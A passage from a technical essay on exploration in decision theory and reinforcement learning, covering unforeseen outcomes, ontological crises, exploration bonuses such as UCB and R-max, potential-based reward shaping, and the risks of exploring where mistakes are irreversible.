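This is above 0.6 if u is above −0.3. A patient whose fear of the unknown puts u below −0.3 will take the old medicine, even though they would rather bet on the new one to succeed. Karni and Vierø point out that this combination of choices is evidence that the patient has undescribed outcomes in mind. An agent that left these outcomes out would take the new medicine, because it succeeds in 70% of the cases the agent can describe, and 0.7 is more than 0.6.

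The utility of an unseen state can lie outside the range of known utilities, as it does for this patient. A side effect can be worse than a treatment that doesn't work, and a discovery can be better than anything the agent has seen. A default utility between the known minimum and maximum rules out both possibilities.

Karni and Vierø make sense of preferences about outcomes nobody can describe by limiting the choices they consider. Someone can promise to deliver "whatever the new effect turns out to be, if there is one", and keep the promise if an effect appears. Their theory excludes promises of an unknown outcome in a state where everything that happens is already familiar, because nobody could keep them. For the same reason, they do not simply add "none of the above" to the outcomes of the standard theory, which would require the agent to consider receiving it for certain.

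The resulting number measures the patient's fear of the unknown or excitement about it. Karni and Vierø use the same number for every action, and only the probability of a surprise varies. Their agent therefore cannot look forward to the surprises of a film festival while dreading those of a new drug. Steele and Stefánsson think an agent should judge unknown outcomes using the same sorts of evidence it uses for other outcomes, which would let it do both. Their approach is more useful for an agent deciding where to explore, provided it has met enough surprises of each kind to learn from.

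### When the unknown turns up

After discovering a new possibility, the agent has to revise its old beliefs to include it. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but could not have considered finding a new continent. They propose that the agent should shift probability from the old possibilities to the new one without changing the old ones' relative probabilities.

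Suppose doctors find that the new medicine can cause a rash. The patient might now give the rash a probability of 0.06 and further surprises 0.04, leaving success at 0.63 and failure at 0.27. Or the patient might decide they know less than they thought and give the rash 0.1 and further surprises 0.2, leaving success at 0.49 and failure at 0.21. In both cases success is still 7/3 times as likely as failure. The later theory allows for either reaction. For example, exploring the Earth left fewer regions to discover, while finding the structure of DNA raised new questions.

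Steele and Stefánsson give a counterexample to the proportional rule. Someone sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although the person had already considered both possibilities. Defenders of the rule can say that the person first became aware of a new possibility and then changed their mind in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson reply that no further evidence arrived to explain the second step. The example seems decisive against the rule as a general requirement, though the rule may still work where the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones.

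They defend a weaker requirement on agents that expect to become more aware. Suppose an agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4 and some other weather 0.2. It may expect these probabilities to change once it works out what the other weather is, but the average of the values it expects for each must equal its current value. Otherwise a bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that it considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. Similarly, if the agent predicts that it will prefer staying at home to going to the beach once it is more aware, and no less rational or informed, it should already prefer to stay at home. So an agent cannot coherently be hopeful about the unknown while expecting to be disappointed by it. The requirement does not apply if the agent has reason to distrust its later self, as it might after taking a mind-altering drug or becoming a vampire.

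### When a new model replaces the old one

Sometimes an agent has to replace its whole model of the world rather than add to it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its utility function may no longer apply to anything in the model. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids this problem because its utility depends only on the reward it receives. He finds that unsatisfactory because people who build agents usually care about changes in the world, for which reward is only a proxy.

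He proposes translating each state of the new model into a mixture of states of the old one. If φ(o | n) is the weight that new state n gives to old state o, the new state's utility is

U_new(n) = Σ_o φ(o | n) U_old(o).

A program finds the weights by searching for two translations, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. An agent should be able to translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as if it had made the prediction in the original model. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

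De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. It can see when it is at either end but cannot tell the middle positions apart. The best mapping found in ten searches matched the ends to the ends and split the new central position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If the old middle positions had utilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the new central one would have a utility of about 0.4.

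De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, and the search becomes impractical for large ones. He offers it as a starting point. Programmers could, he suggests, list many possible models in advance and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on, but this would help only if the list included the right model.

The formula always gives an average of old utilities, so it can't assign a newly discovered state a higher utility than the best state in the old model. An agent that has already reached that best state has no reason to look for a better kind of state, however wrong its old model was. Karni and Vierø's patient, by contrast, can assign the unknown a higher utility than anything familiar.

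### Missing probability

AIXI has a related gap, in that the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. This happens because its prior includes programs that make predictions for a while and then stop, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider whether the missing probability represents the chance that observations will stop because the agent has died, or the agent's ignorance of what comes next.

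If it means ignorance, they suggest calculating expected utility with the Choquet integral, a method from the theory of imprecise probability. For utilities of 0 or more, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where b runs upwards from 0 and ν(u ≥ b) is the probability the model guarantees to outcomes with a utility of at least b.

Suppose an unfamiliar action can lead only to an outcome with utility 1 or an outcome with utility 0.4. The model gives each a probability of 0.4, so 0.2 of the probability is missing. The agent is certain to get a utility of at least 0.4, so the part of the integral from 0 to 0.4 contributes 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Only the better outcome has a utility above 0.4, and its guaranteed probability is 0.4, so the part from 0.4 to 1 contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total is 0.64, the same as if the agent had given all the missing probability to the worse outcome.

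| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Value of the action |
|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.56 |
| Ignorance, valued by the Choquet integral | 0.64 |
| Rescaling the other probabilities to total 1 | 0.70 |

An agent with a familiar alternative worth 0.6 would reject the unfamiliar action if it treated the gap as death, but would choose the unfamiliar action under either of the other two treatments.

The difference disappears if the action could also lead to an outcome worth 0, even if the model gives that outcome no probability. The Choquet integral then assigns the missing 0.2 to that outcome, and the value falls to 0.56. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that when the lowest possible reward is 0, the Choquet integral gives the same value as AIXI's usual formula, which counts no reward after the predictions stop.

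In one example, the lowest possible reward is 1. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 1/2 chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the predictions means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, and the agent should prefer action 1. If it means ignorance, the agent counts on a reward of 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 for as long as the predictions last. Always taking action 2 is then worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and the agent should prefer it.

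Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death. The Choquet integral also has a technical advantage, since a program can approximate the value ever more closely from below for a broad class of utility functions. But they doubt its pessimism, because not knowing what will happen is no reason in itself to expect the worst. They suggest looking instead for a well-justified way to rescale the probabilities, as Solomonoff did for prediction. Their doubt seems right for an agent that has to explore. Assuming the worst whenever a model's predictions run out amounts to giving unseen states the minimum utility by default, and the same kind of caution can lead an agent to give up utility to avoid free information.

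### Worth that a visit does not reveal

An agent can't always find out what a state is worth by going there, as it could in the cases so far. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a charity that prevents malaria in Africa. She cares whether the money saves someone's life, but she usually won't see it happen.

In the worst case, nothing the agent can observe gives it evidence about the things it values. Suppose one of two levers produces an unseen good with a utility of 1, the other does nothing, and the agent sees the same thing whichever it pulls. If it starts out thinking either lever is equally likely to be the good one, each will always have an expected utility of 0.5. The agent can still maximise expected utility by pulling either lever, but an exploration bonus would only make it try both without learning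 which one does good.

An agent can learn the utility of a state if some experiment can reveal it, even if the experiment loses a lot of utility. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes an agent that wants paperclips inside a closed box. It can shape scrap metal by moving levers on the outside, and it can open a shutter to see the result, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. To keep any paperclips, the agent has to leave the shutter closed most of the time.

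Suppose one lever setting produces paperclips worth 0.6 per round, and an untried setting produces paperclips worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Testing the untried setting ruins that round's output, so the agent gives up 0.6. Half the time it then gains 0.4 on every later round, an average of 0.2, so the test is worthwhile only if more than three rounds follow it. If the test didn't ruin the output, the agent would give up only 0.1 on average, and a single later round would be enough.

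The essay proves that such an experiment exists whenever the reward varies continuously and depends only on differences that the agent could in principle detect. The experiment always ends, and its result equals the reward on average. An agent can then alternate between acting on its current beliefs and running the experiment, and the essay proves a bound on its regret in environments without traps. Its author sees no reason to think that de Blanc's translation would produce a reward function of this kind, so an agent that replaced its model might value differences it could never detect.

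The condition excludes some goals that people might want an agent to have. A robot bodyguard may have to step in front of a bullet, and whether that was worth doing depends on what happens to the other person after the robot can no longer observe anything. A designer can include such outcomes in the robot's utility function, but the robot is then no longer guaranteed to be able to learn what they are worth and has to rely on its prior.

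## Proofs of what an exploration bonus guarantees, and how it changes the goal

A Bayes-optimal agent already accounts for the value of what it will learn, so it doesn't need an exploration bonus. Programmers add bonuses because hardly any agent can do the Bayes-optimal calculation, and because the result depends on how good the prior is. For some bonuses, mathematicians have proved that the agent will lose little payoff whatever the truth turns out to be. But an agent with a bonus no longer chooses by payoff alone, so the bonus may change its goal.

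### Why agents rarely plan exactly

With one unknown slot machine, exact planning is easy. Up to 100 pulls can produce only 5,151 combinations of successes and failures, and a computer can find the best choice for each. With ten unknown machines, the agent has twenty counts to track, and 100 pulls allow about 3 × 10^22 combinations. The Gittins index avoids planning over all these combinations by valuing each machine separately, but it doesn't work in worlds where an action also moves the agent to a new state.

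Researchers usually model such worlds as Markov decision processes. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. An agent that has to learn these probabilities can count how often each action in each state led to each next state. Even a world with five states and two actions has fifty such counts, and exact planning has to consider how every future step might change them. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) explains that exact planning is typically intractable for this reason. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) adds that direct approximations to the calculation can fail very badly.

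An agent that could do the calculation would still depend on its prior. O'Donoghue notes in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* that a wrong prior multiplies the limit on a Bayesian agent's expected regret by a factor that depends on how far the prior is from the truth. For example, if the prior gives every set of possible worlds at least a hundredth of its true probability, the agent's expected regret is at most a hundred times the limit for a correct prior. If the prior gives the true world no probability, this result gives no limit on regret.

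### How often an agent must try an inferior arm

In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that no strategy can do well on every bandit problem without trying inferior arms again and again. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) gives the exact condition for doing well: the expected number of pulls of each inferior arm must grow more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds, T. If arms either pay or don't, a strategy that meets this condition must in the long run pull an inferior arm with average μ_i at least about

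ln T / kl(μ_i, μ*)

times, where μ* is the average of the best arm and

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The quantity kl(p, q) measures how quickly the results of a machine with rate p rule out the rate q.

The agent needs so many pulls because it has to rule out the possibility that the unknown machine is better. Suppose the unknown machine pays out with probability 0.5 and the known one with probability 0.6. If the unknown machine's probability were instead slightly above 0.6, the agent should pull it nearly always. After n pulls of the unknown machine, the results are typically about e^(−n × kl(0.5, 0.6)) times as probable at the higher rate as at the true one. An agent that gave up after half the required number of pulls would therefore have a chance of about 1/√T of giving up on a machine that was really better. It would then pull the worse machine for nearly all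 of the T rounds, so its expected number of mistakes would be about √T, which is more than the condition allows.

The table applies the formula to a million rounds with the known machine paying 0.6.

| True rate of the unknown machine | Pulls required | Payoff lost on them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 677 | 68 |

A machine that is only slightly worse takes many more pulls to rule out, so the total loss rises even though each pull loses less. For a fixed gap between the machines, the unavoidable loss grows with the logarithm of T. But if the gap is about 1/√T, the agent can lose an amount proportional to √T.

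A Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed discount factor makes far fewer trials than this, because it doesn't meet Lai and Robbins's condition. It sometimes abandons the better machine for good and plays the worse one in every later round.

### The upper-confidence rule

A simple bonus is enough to keep an agent trying every arm about as often as it should. The upper-confidence rule gives each arm a score,

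average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current round and n is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm. The agent pulls the arm with the highest score. The added term shrinks when the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly while it pulls others.

The known slot machine's rate is certain, so it needs no added term and its score is always 0.6. Suppose the agent starts with the unknown machine, and it never pays. Then the unknown machine's average is 0, and its score is just the added term.

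| Round | Failures so far | Score of the unknown machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.18 | Unknown |
| 3 | 2 | 1.05 | Unknown |
| 10 | 9 | 0.72 | Unknown |
| 17 | 16 | 0.595 | Known |
| 18 | 16 | 0.601 | Unknown |
| 19 | 17 | 0.589 | Known |
| 22 | 17 | 0.603 | Unknown |

The agent tries the useless machine 16 times before it first switches away, and it comes back one round later. After that, it waits longer and longer between tries. After 30 failures it comes back in round 222, and after 50 in round 8,104. In a million rounds it pulls the machine about 77 times, compared with the 15 that Lai and Robbins's formula requires. The extra pulls ensure that the agent never permanently abandons a good machine after an unlucky start.

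Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that simple rules like this one keep regret logarithmic at every stage, not only in the long run, whenever payoffs stay within a fixed range. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives the limit for K arms as

(8K/Δ) ln T + 5K,

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best. With two machines that pay 0.9 and 0.6, this comes to about 747 over a million rounds, while an agent that never tries the better machine loses 300,000. Over a thousand rounds, however, the limit is 378, and never trying the better machine loses only 300. So the guarantee is very useful for an agent with a long future and nearly useless for one with a short future.

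The proof depends on the size of the added term, c. By a standard inequality, the chance that the average of n pulls falls short of the true rate by more than c is at most e^(−2nc²). If c is √(2 ln t / n), this is 1/t⁴, which shrinks so fast that all such errors together add only a constant to the regret. Without such an error, the best arm's score is at least μ*, and an inferior arm's score is at most μ_i + 2c. The agent can therefore choose the inferior arm only while 2c is at least Δ_i, the gap between the two arms' true rates, which means it has pulled that arm at most 8 ln t / Δ_i² times. Each pull adds Δ_i to the regret, so the arm contributes about 8 ln t / Δ_i in total.

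### Worlds with many states

The R-max algorithm, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, applies the same optimism to Markov decision processes. The agent chooses a threshold, such as 100 trials. If it has tried an action fewer than 100 times in a given state, it assumes that the action leads to the highest possible reward. It estimates the results of all other actions from its data, then plans as if this model were true. Either its plan keeps it among familiar actions, where its model is accurate and its choices are nearly the best, or it soon reaches an unfamiliar action and learns from trying it. With five states and two actions in each, it can try unfamiliar actions at most 5 × 2 × 100 = 1,000 times.

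Kolter and Ng describe algorithms of this kind as having a PAC-MDP guarantee, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With high probability, the value of the agent's policy is within a small ε of the best possible value on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the proof does not establish when the bad steps occur. Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman proved the same kind of guarantee for a count-based bonus, which adds β/√n to the reward for an action the agent has tried n times, where β is a constant.

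In a world with many states, a bonus also has to affect choices made well before the agent reaches the unexplored action. Suppose an unvisited room at the end of a corridor carries a bonus of 1. An agent that considered only the bonus for its next move would have no reason to set off from the other end. If the agent includes the bonus in its value estimates, the room next door becomes more valuable because it leads to the unvisited room, then the room before that does, and so on back along the corridor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus is still worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 nine rooms further back. Random exploration is a poor substitute, because an agent that tossed a coin between going forward and going back would make ten forward moves in a row only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

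Adding up bonuses along a route can exaggerate how uncertain the route is. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that leads to one unknown reward with another that leads through a chain of ten. They set the numbers so that the agent is equally uncertain about the two totals. If the standard deviation of the single reward is 1 and the agent has tried each action 100 times, its estimate of either total has a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical bonus is also 0.1 for the single reward, but it is 0.032 for each reward in the chain, which adds up to 0.32. This sum is too large because errors in the ten separate estimates partly cancel out.

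The agent has to take the chain ten times as often as the single reward before their bonuses are equal. O'Donoghue and colleagues ran this example 500 times with the single reward averaging 1 and the chain averaging 0, and the agent with the ordinary bonus took much longer to learn which was better. Their alternative carries back variances, which add up correctly when errors are independent, and takes the square root only at the end.

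### A bonus that shrinks faster

Kolter and Ng asked how small a bonus could be if the aim was to match the Bayes-optimal agent. Their bonus is β/(1 + n), where n includes any imaginary observations that the prior is equivalent to. After 10,000 trials, with β equal to 1, it is about 0.0001, while 1/√n is still 0.01. The agent adds this bonus to the rewards and plans as though its beliefs would never change, so it faces an ordinary planning problem that a computer can solve.

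They proved that if the agent looks H steps ahead and β is 2H², it does nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal policy on all but a limited number of steps. The proof uses the fact that after n observations, one more shifts the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. The benefit of learning therefore shrinks at the same rate, and a bonus of 2H²/(1 + n) is always at least as large as that benefit. As a result, the agent never values an action less than the Bayes-optimal agent does, and its overestimates fade as it gathers data.

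The limit on the number of bad steps is proportional to

S × A × H⁶/ε²,

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For five states, two actions, six steps of lookahead and an ε of 0.1, this is about 47 million, leaving out constants and logarithms. The best general limit that Kolter and Ng knew of for PAC-MDP algorithms that build a model of the world is proportional to S² × A × H⁶/ε³, or about 2.3 billion. These figures are far too large to be useful predictions. In a small simulation of this size, a β of 2.5 worked much better than the 72 that the theorem requires, and the faster-shrinking bonus earned more than β/√n. Strong but wrong priors hurt the agent, because they reduced its bonus while giving it a poor model.

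Kolter and Ng also proved that a bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n can't satisfy the PAC-MDP standard. In their counterexample, an unknown arm pays 1 with probability 0.75, and a known arm pays slightly less than 0.75, or about 0.70 when the bonus is 1/n. After 22 pulls of the unknown arm, there is a 16% chance that it has paid 14 times or fewer. Its average plus the bonus is then at most 14/22 + 1/22 = 0.68, so the agent switches to the known arm and never goes back. The average of n pulls typically misses the true rate by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes too small to make up for ordinary bad luck.

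The Bayes-optimal policy also fails the PAC-MDP standard, which compares the agent with one that knows which world it is in. The Bayesian standard compares it with the best choice that someone with its beliefs could make. An agent that has dropped the 90% slot machine after one failure falls short of the PAC-MDP standard in every later round but still meets the Bayesian one.

No agent can satisfy both standards in such a case. PAC-MDP requires the agent to keep testing until it is nearly certain of the truth, even if it doesn't expect to recover the reward it loses by testing. For an agent with a fixed utility function and a prior it has good reason to trust, the Bayesian standard seems right. PAC-MDP makes more sense for a designer who doesn't trust the agent's prior and is willing to give up some reward to protect against errors in it.

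### Rising discount factors and fading bonuses

The Gittins index falls short of Lai and Robbins's standard for a similar reason. Using a discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to planning for a future that lasts ten rounds on average, while their standard requires good results over every long future. Farias and Gutin (2022), in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, deal with this by raising the discount factor as time passes. They also replace the index with an overestimate that is much easier to compute.

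Assuming, as before, that one more pull will reveal the machine's exact rate gives a simple overestimate of its index. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent still leaves the unknown machine after one failure. But when the discount factor rises past 0.926, the machine's index rises back above 0.6, and the agent tries it again. Farias and Gutin proved that if the discount factor rises at the right rate, the rule's regret matches Lai and Robbins's lower limit exactly in the long run, for arms that either pay or don't. Their rule also had lower regret than Thompson sampling in simulations.

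Other bonuses reward the agent for information gain, which is how much an observation reduces its uncertainty about how the world works. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) proved in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that these bonuses fade to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain. A bonus for failing to predict the next observation need not fade. If a machine pays at random half the time, the agent can never predict its next payoff, so it keeps receiving the bonus. By contrast, the expected information gain from a pull falls from about 0.28 bits under the flat prior to 0.007 bits after 50 successes and 50 failures.

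A bonus for information gain can still reward useless information. Suppose the agent is certain that a machine's rate is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. It could learn a lot by pulling this machine, but it could never find that the machine is better than the one that pays 0.6. The bonus would eventually fade, but only after the agent had given up payoff for knowledge it could not use.

### An estimate, an optimistic belief or a new goal

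An exploration bonus can approximate planning. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) treat bonuses as corrections for agents that misjudge what information or a position is worth. The bonus then stands in for the learning component of the Gittins index, and the agent's utility function stays the same. They show that an agent's regret relative to the Bayes-optimal agent is the sum of its losses on the steps where its estimates lead it to a worse action. A bonus of the wrong size therefore adds no regret if it still leads to the right choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, any bonus above 0.1 makes the greedy agent try the unknown machine once, but a bonus still above 0.267 after one failure would make it try again when it should stop.

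A bonus can also resemble an optimistic prior. Suppose a greedy agent starts as if it had a flat prior and had already seen nine successes from the unknown machine. It expects the machine to pay 10/11 of the time, and if the machine keeps failing, the agent tries it six times before its estimate falls below 0.6. This agent has no bonus and updates by Bayes' rule, so it explores only because its prior is too optimistic.

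The upper-confidence rule can't be explained in this way. Between rounds 17 and 18 in the table above, the unknown machine's score rises from 0.595 to 0.601, although the agent has pulled only the other machine and learned nothing new. A coherent agent's estimate of an independent machine would not change without evidence. The score makes more sense as the estimate of an agent that grows more patient over time, like Farias and Gutin's. But an agent whose discount factor keeps rising doesn't have a fixed utility function either.

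Finally, the bonus can give the agent a new goal. O'Donoghue derives a count-based bonus from a utility function that rewards uncertainty about value. For a normally distributed belief, the agent values an option at its mean plus its variance divided by 2τ, where τ controls how much it likes uncertainty. If the mean is 0.5, the variance 0.04 and τ is 0.2, the option is worth 0.5 + 0.04/0.4 = 0.6, so the agent is indifferent between it and the known machine. O'Donoghue proves that adjusting τ over time keeps regret in the original rewards close to the lowest possible, so an agent can score well by its original utility function while maximising a different one.

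These interpretations lead to different behaviour when there is nothing useful to learn. Suppose the agent is certain that a machine pays exactly half the time, and it maximises payoff plus a bonus of 1/√n for its nth pull of that machine. It will prefer this machine to the known one until the bonus falls to 0.1, which takes about 100 pulls and loses about 10 in payoff. This is a mistake if the bonus is meant to estimate the value of what the agent will learn, since that value is zero, but not if the bonus is part of what the agent wants. An agent that cared only about payoff and understood this might want to remove the bonus.

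Calling the agent coherent doesn't settle which interpretation is right. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, if the function can depend on the whole history. One such function assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do after a given history and 0 to anything else. So the agent that never tries the unknown machine maximises some utility function, and so does the agent that pulls a worthless machine 100 times. The claim that a utility maximiser needs no bonus has content only if we fix the utility function before looking at the agent's behaviour, for example by saying that the agent cares about the machines' payoffs.

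### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Once the utility function is fixed, we can say exactly which added rewards preserve it. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) shows how an added reward can change which behaviour is best, using a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and gains 100 at a goal. To help it learn, a programmer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. One move forward and one back now earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 in total, so without discounting the bicycle does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem with a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

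The remedy is to take back the 3 whenever the bicycle moves away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. The best policy with the added reward is then also the best policy without it. The added rewards cancel along any route. The first move adds γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0). The second adds γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1), which discounting multiplies by γ, so its −γΦ(s_1) cancels the γΦ(s_1) from the first move. If the potentials are bounded, everything cancels over an endless future except −Φ(s_0). That depends only on where the agent starts, so it lowers or raises the value of every policy equally.

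Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make the wrong policy best in some world.

This kind of reward is closely related to optimism. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied Q-learning, in which a program estimates the future reward for each action in each state and adjusts its estimates after every step. A program that receives the added reward makes the same adjustments as one that doesn't receive it but starts with estimates higher by Φ(s) for each state s. If both choose by comparing the estimates for different actions, as almost all such programs do, they behave identically. A program can take exponentially long to find a goal for the first time if its starting estimates are too low, but the time grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and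 the environment is deterministic.

A novelty bonus does not usually fit Ng and colleagues' formula, because it depends on how often the agent has visited a state as well as on the state itself. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such bonuses are common although they can change the best policy. It describes a method by Grant Forbes and colleagues that converts them into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, but only for tasks that end.

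Lidayan and colleagues extend the formula by letting the potential depend on everything the agent has observed. The added reward is then γφ(h') − φ(h), where h is the agent's history before a step and h' is its history afterwards. They prove that a reward of this form never changes which learning strategy is Bayes-optimal, and that no other added reward can guarantee this.

One experiment tested the difference with two arms that give a reward 10% and 90% of the time and a budget of ten pulls. Early in training, the learning agent explored too much. To encourage exploitation, the experimenters counted how many times it had pulled whichever arm gave a reward first. Using this count as a potential sped up training, and the agent still reached the best strategy. Using it as a direct reward taught the agent to stick with that arm, even when it was the 10% arm.

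The second experiment had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, and used a potential equal to the number of different levers the agent had tried. Once the agent has tried them all, the potential stays at 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the potential then adds a reward of 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 whichever lever the agent pulls, so it no longer affects the choice. The agent tried more levers than it did without the potential and then settled on the rewarding one. An agent with a direct reward for varied behaviour kept leaving the rewarding lever to pull others.

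Lidayan and colleagues' theorem also implies that a safe bonus can't make a perfect planner explore more, because the bonus leaves the Bayes-optimal strategy unchanged. It can still help an agent that plans poorly or starts with bad estimates. A bonus that does make a perfect planner explore more has changed the planner's goal.

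## Proofs that thorough exploration is dangerous where mistakes are permanent

An agent that tries a bad slot machine loses a little payoff and can then go back to a better one. The upper-confidence rule and most guarantees for agents in worlds with many states rely on this ability to recover. If a single pull could destroy the agent, a rule that keeps trying every machine would be much harder to defend.

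### The assumption that mistakes can be undone

An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other, which makes every mistake temporary. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that theorists also have less obvious ways of assuming that mistakes are temporary. Some reset the agent at regular intervals, and others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent in a permanent disaster gets a perfect score by that second measure, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

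Without some such assumption, no agent can guarantee low regret. Leike describes a choice between two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent can't tell which is which until after its first step, when it can no longer switch. If it picks the first action, its regret after T steps is 0 if that action was the good one and T if it wasn't. If it tosses a fair coin, its expected regret is T/2 in either case.

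A Bayes-optimal agent takes the danger into account before it acts. Suppose its discount factor is 0.99 and its known machine pays 0.6 per pull, which is worth 60 in total. An untried lever will either pay 1 on every pull, worth 100, or pay nothing. If the agent can go back after a failure, it gives up only one pull, so it should try the lever when the chance of success p satisfies

100p + 59.4(1 − p) > 60,

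which means a chance above 1.5%. If a failure leaves the agent with nothing forever, it should try the lever only when 100p > 60, which means a chance above 60%.

An exploration bonus that depends only on how often the agent has tried an action ignores whether a mistake would be permanent. The upper-confidence rule pulls a worthless arm about 77 times in a million rounds. If each pull had a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it would have only a 46% chance of surviving all 77.

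*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask for help but can decline to act in unfamiliar situations. If each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution, a cautious rule keeps the agent's expected regret growing more slowly than time. But if every situation is very unlike the ones the agent knows, no rule can achieve this, because the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial.

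### Knowledge-seeking agents

The designers of the most thorough explorers borrowed from knowledge-seeking agents, which ignore reward and do whatever they expect to teach them most about which environment they are in. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter described a version for environments with random events in 2013. It measures what it learns by how far its beliefs move. If w(ν | h) is the probability of environment ν after history h, and h' is what happens next, the information gain is

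Σ_ν w(ν | hh') log₂ [w(ν | hh') / w(ν | h)].

Suppose a machine pays either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent considers the two rates equally likely. A demonstration that revealed the rate would give the agent 1 bit of information. A single pull gives it 0.53 bits, because either result leaves it 90% sure of the rate.

The entropy of an agent's prior, which measures its initial uncertainty, limits the total amount the agent can expect to learn. An agent that initially considers 1,024 environments equally likely has 10 bits of uncertainty. On average, it can therefore make at most 100 explorations that are each expected to yield at least 0.1 bits. A prior over all computable environments can also have finite entropy if it gives slightly less weight to long programs than AIXI's usual prior does.

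### Agents that learn to act optimally in every computable world

AIXI fails both of Lattimore and Hutter's standards because it can stop exploring too early. To meet either standard, an agent generally has to keep exploring forever, each time for long enough to reach rewards at the end of a long path. Leike measures "long enough" by the effective horizon, the number of steps after which all later steps together carry only a small share of the total weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the next 44 steps carries less than 1%.

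Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp combines AIXI with a knowledge-seeking agent. At each step it calculates how much it could expect to learn over its effective horizon. If that amount is above a threshold, it explores for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step towards the highest expected reward and checks again. The threshold slowly falls to zero, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties. BayesExp meets the weak standard, which applies only on average over time, if its effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

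Thompson sampling can also work in general environments. The agent draws one environment from its current beliefs, acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were real, and then draws again. If the drawn environment predicts too much reward, the agent earns less than predicted and assigns that environment less probability. Acting on an environment that predicts too little reward may not expose the error, but the agent also sometimes draws an environment close to the true one and then earns more than the pessimistic one predicted.

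Leike proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best available value shrinks to zero. If the agent can recover from any earlier mistake and discounting meets mild conditions, its regret grows more slowly than time. Leike leaves open whether Thompson sampling meets the weak standard, but Cohen and colleagues say it does.

Thompson sampling can explore more than the agent's own prior justifies. Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.95, exactly one of 100 other arms always gives 1, and the rest give 0. In every environment the agent might sample, the best arm is one of the 100, so the agent never chooses the safe arm. It tries about 50 arms on average before it finds the good one. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stays with the safe arm, because trying another arm has a 1% chance of gaining 0.5 in total discounted reward and a 99% chance of losing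 0.95.

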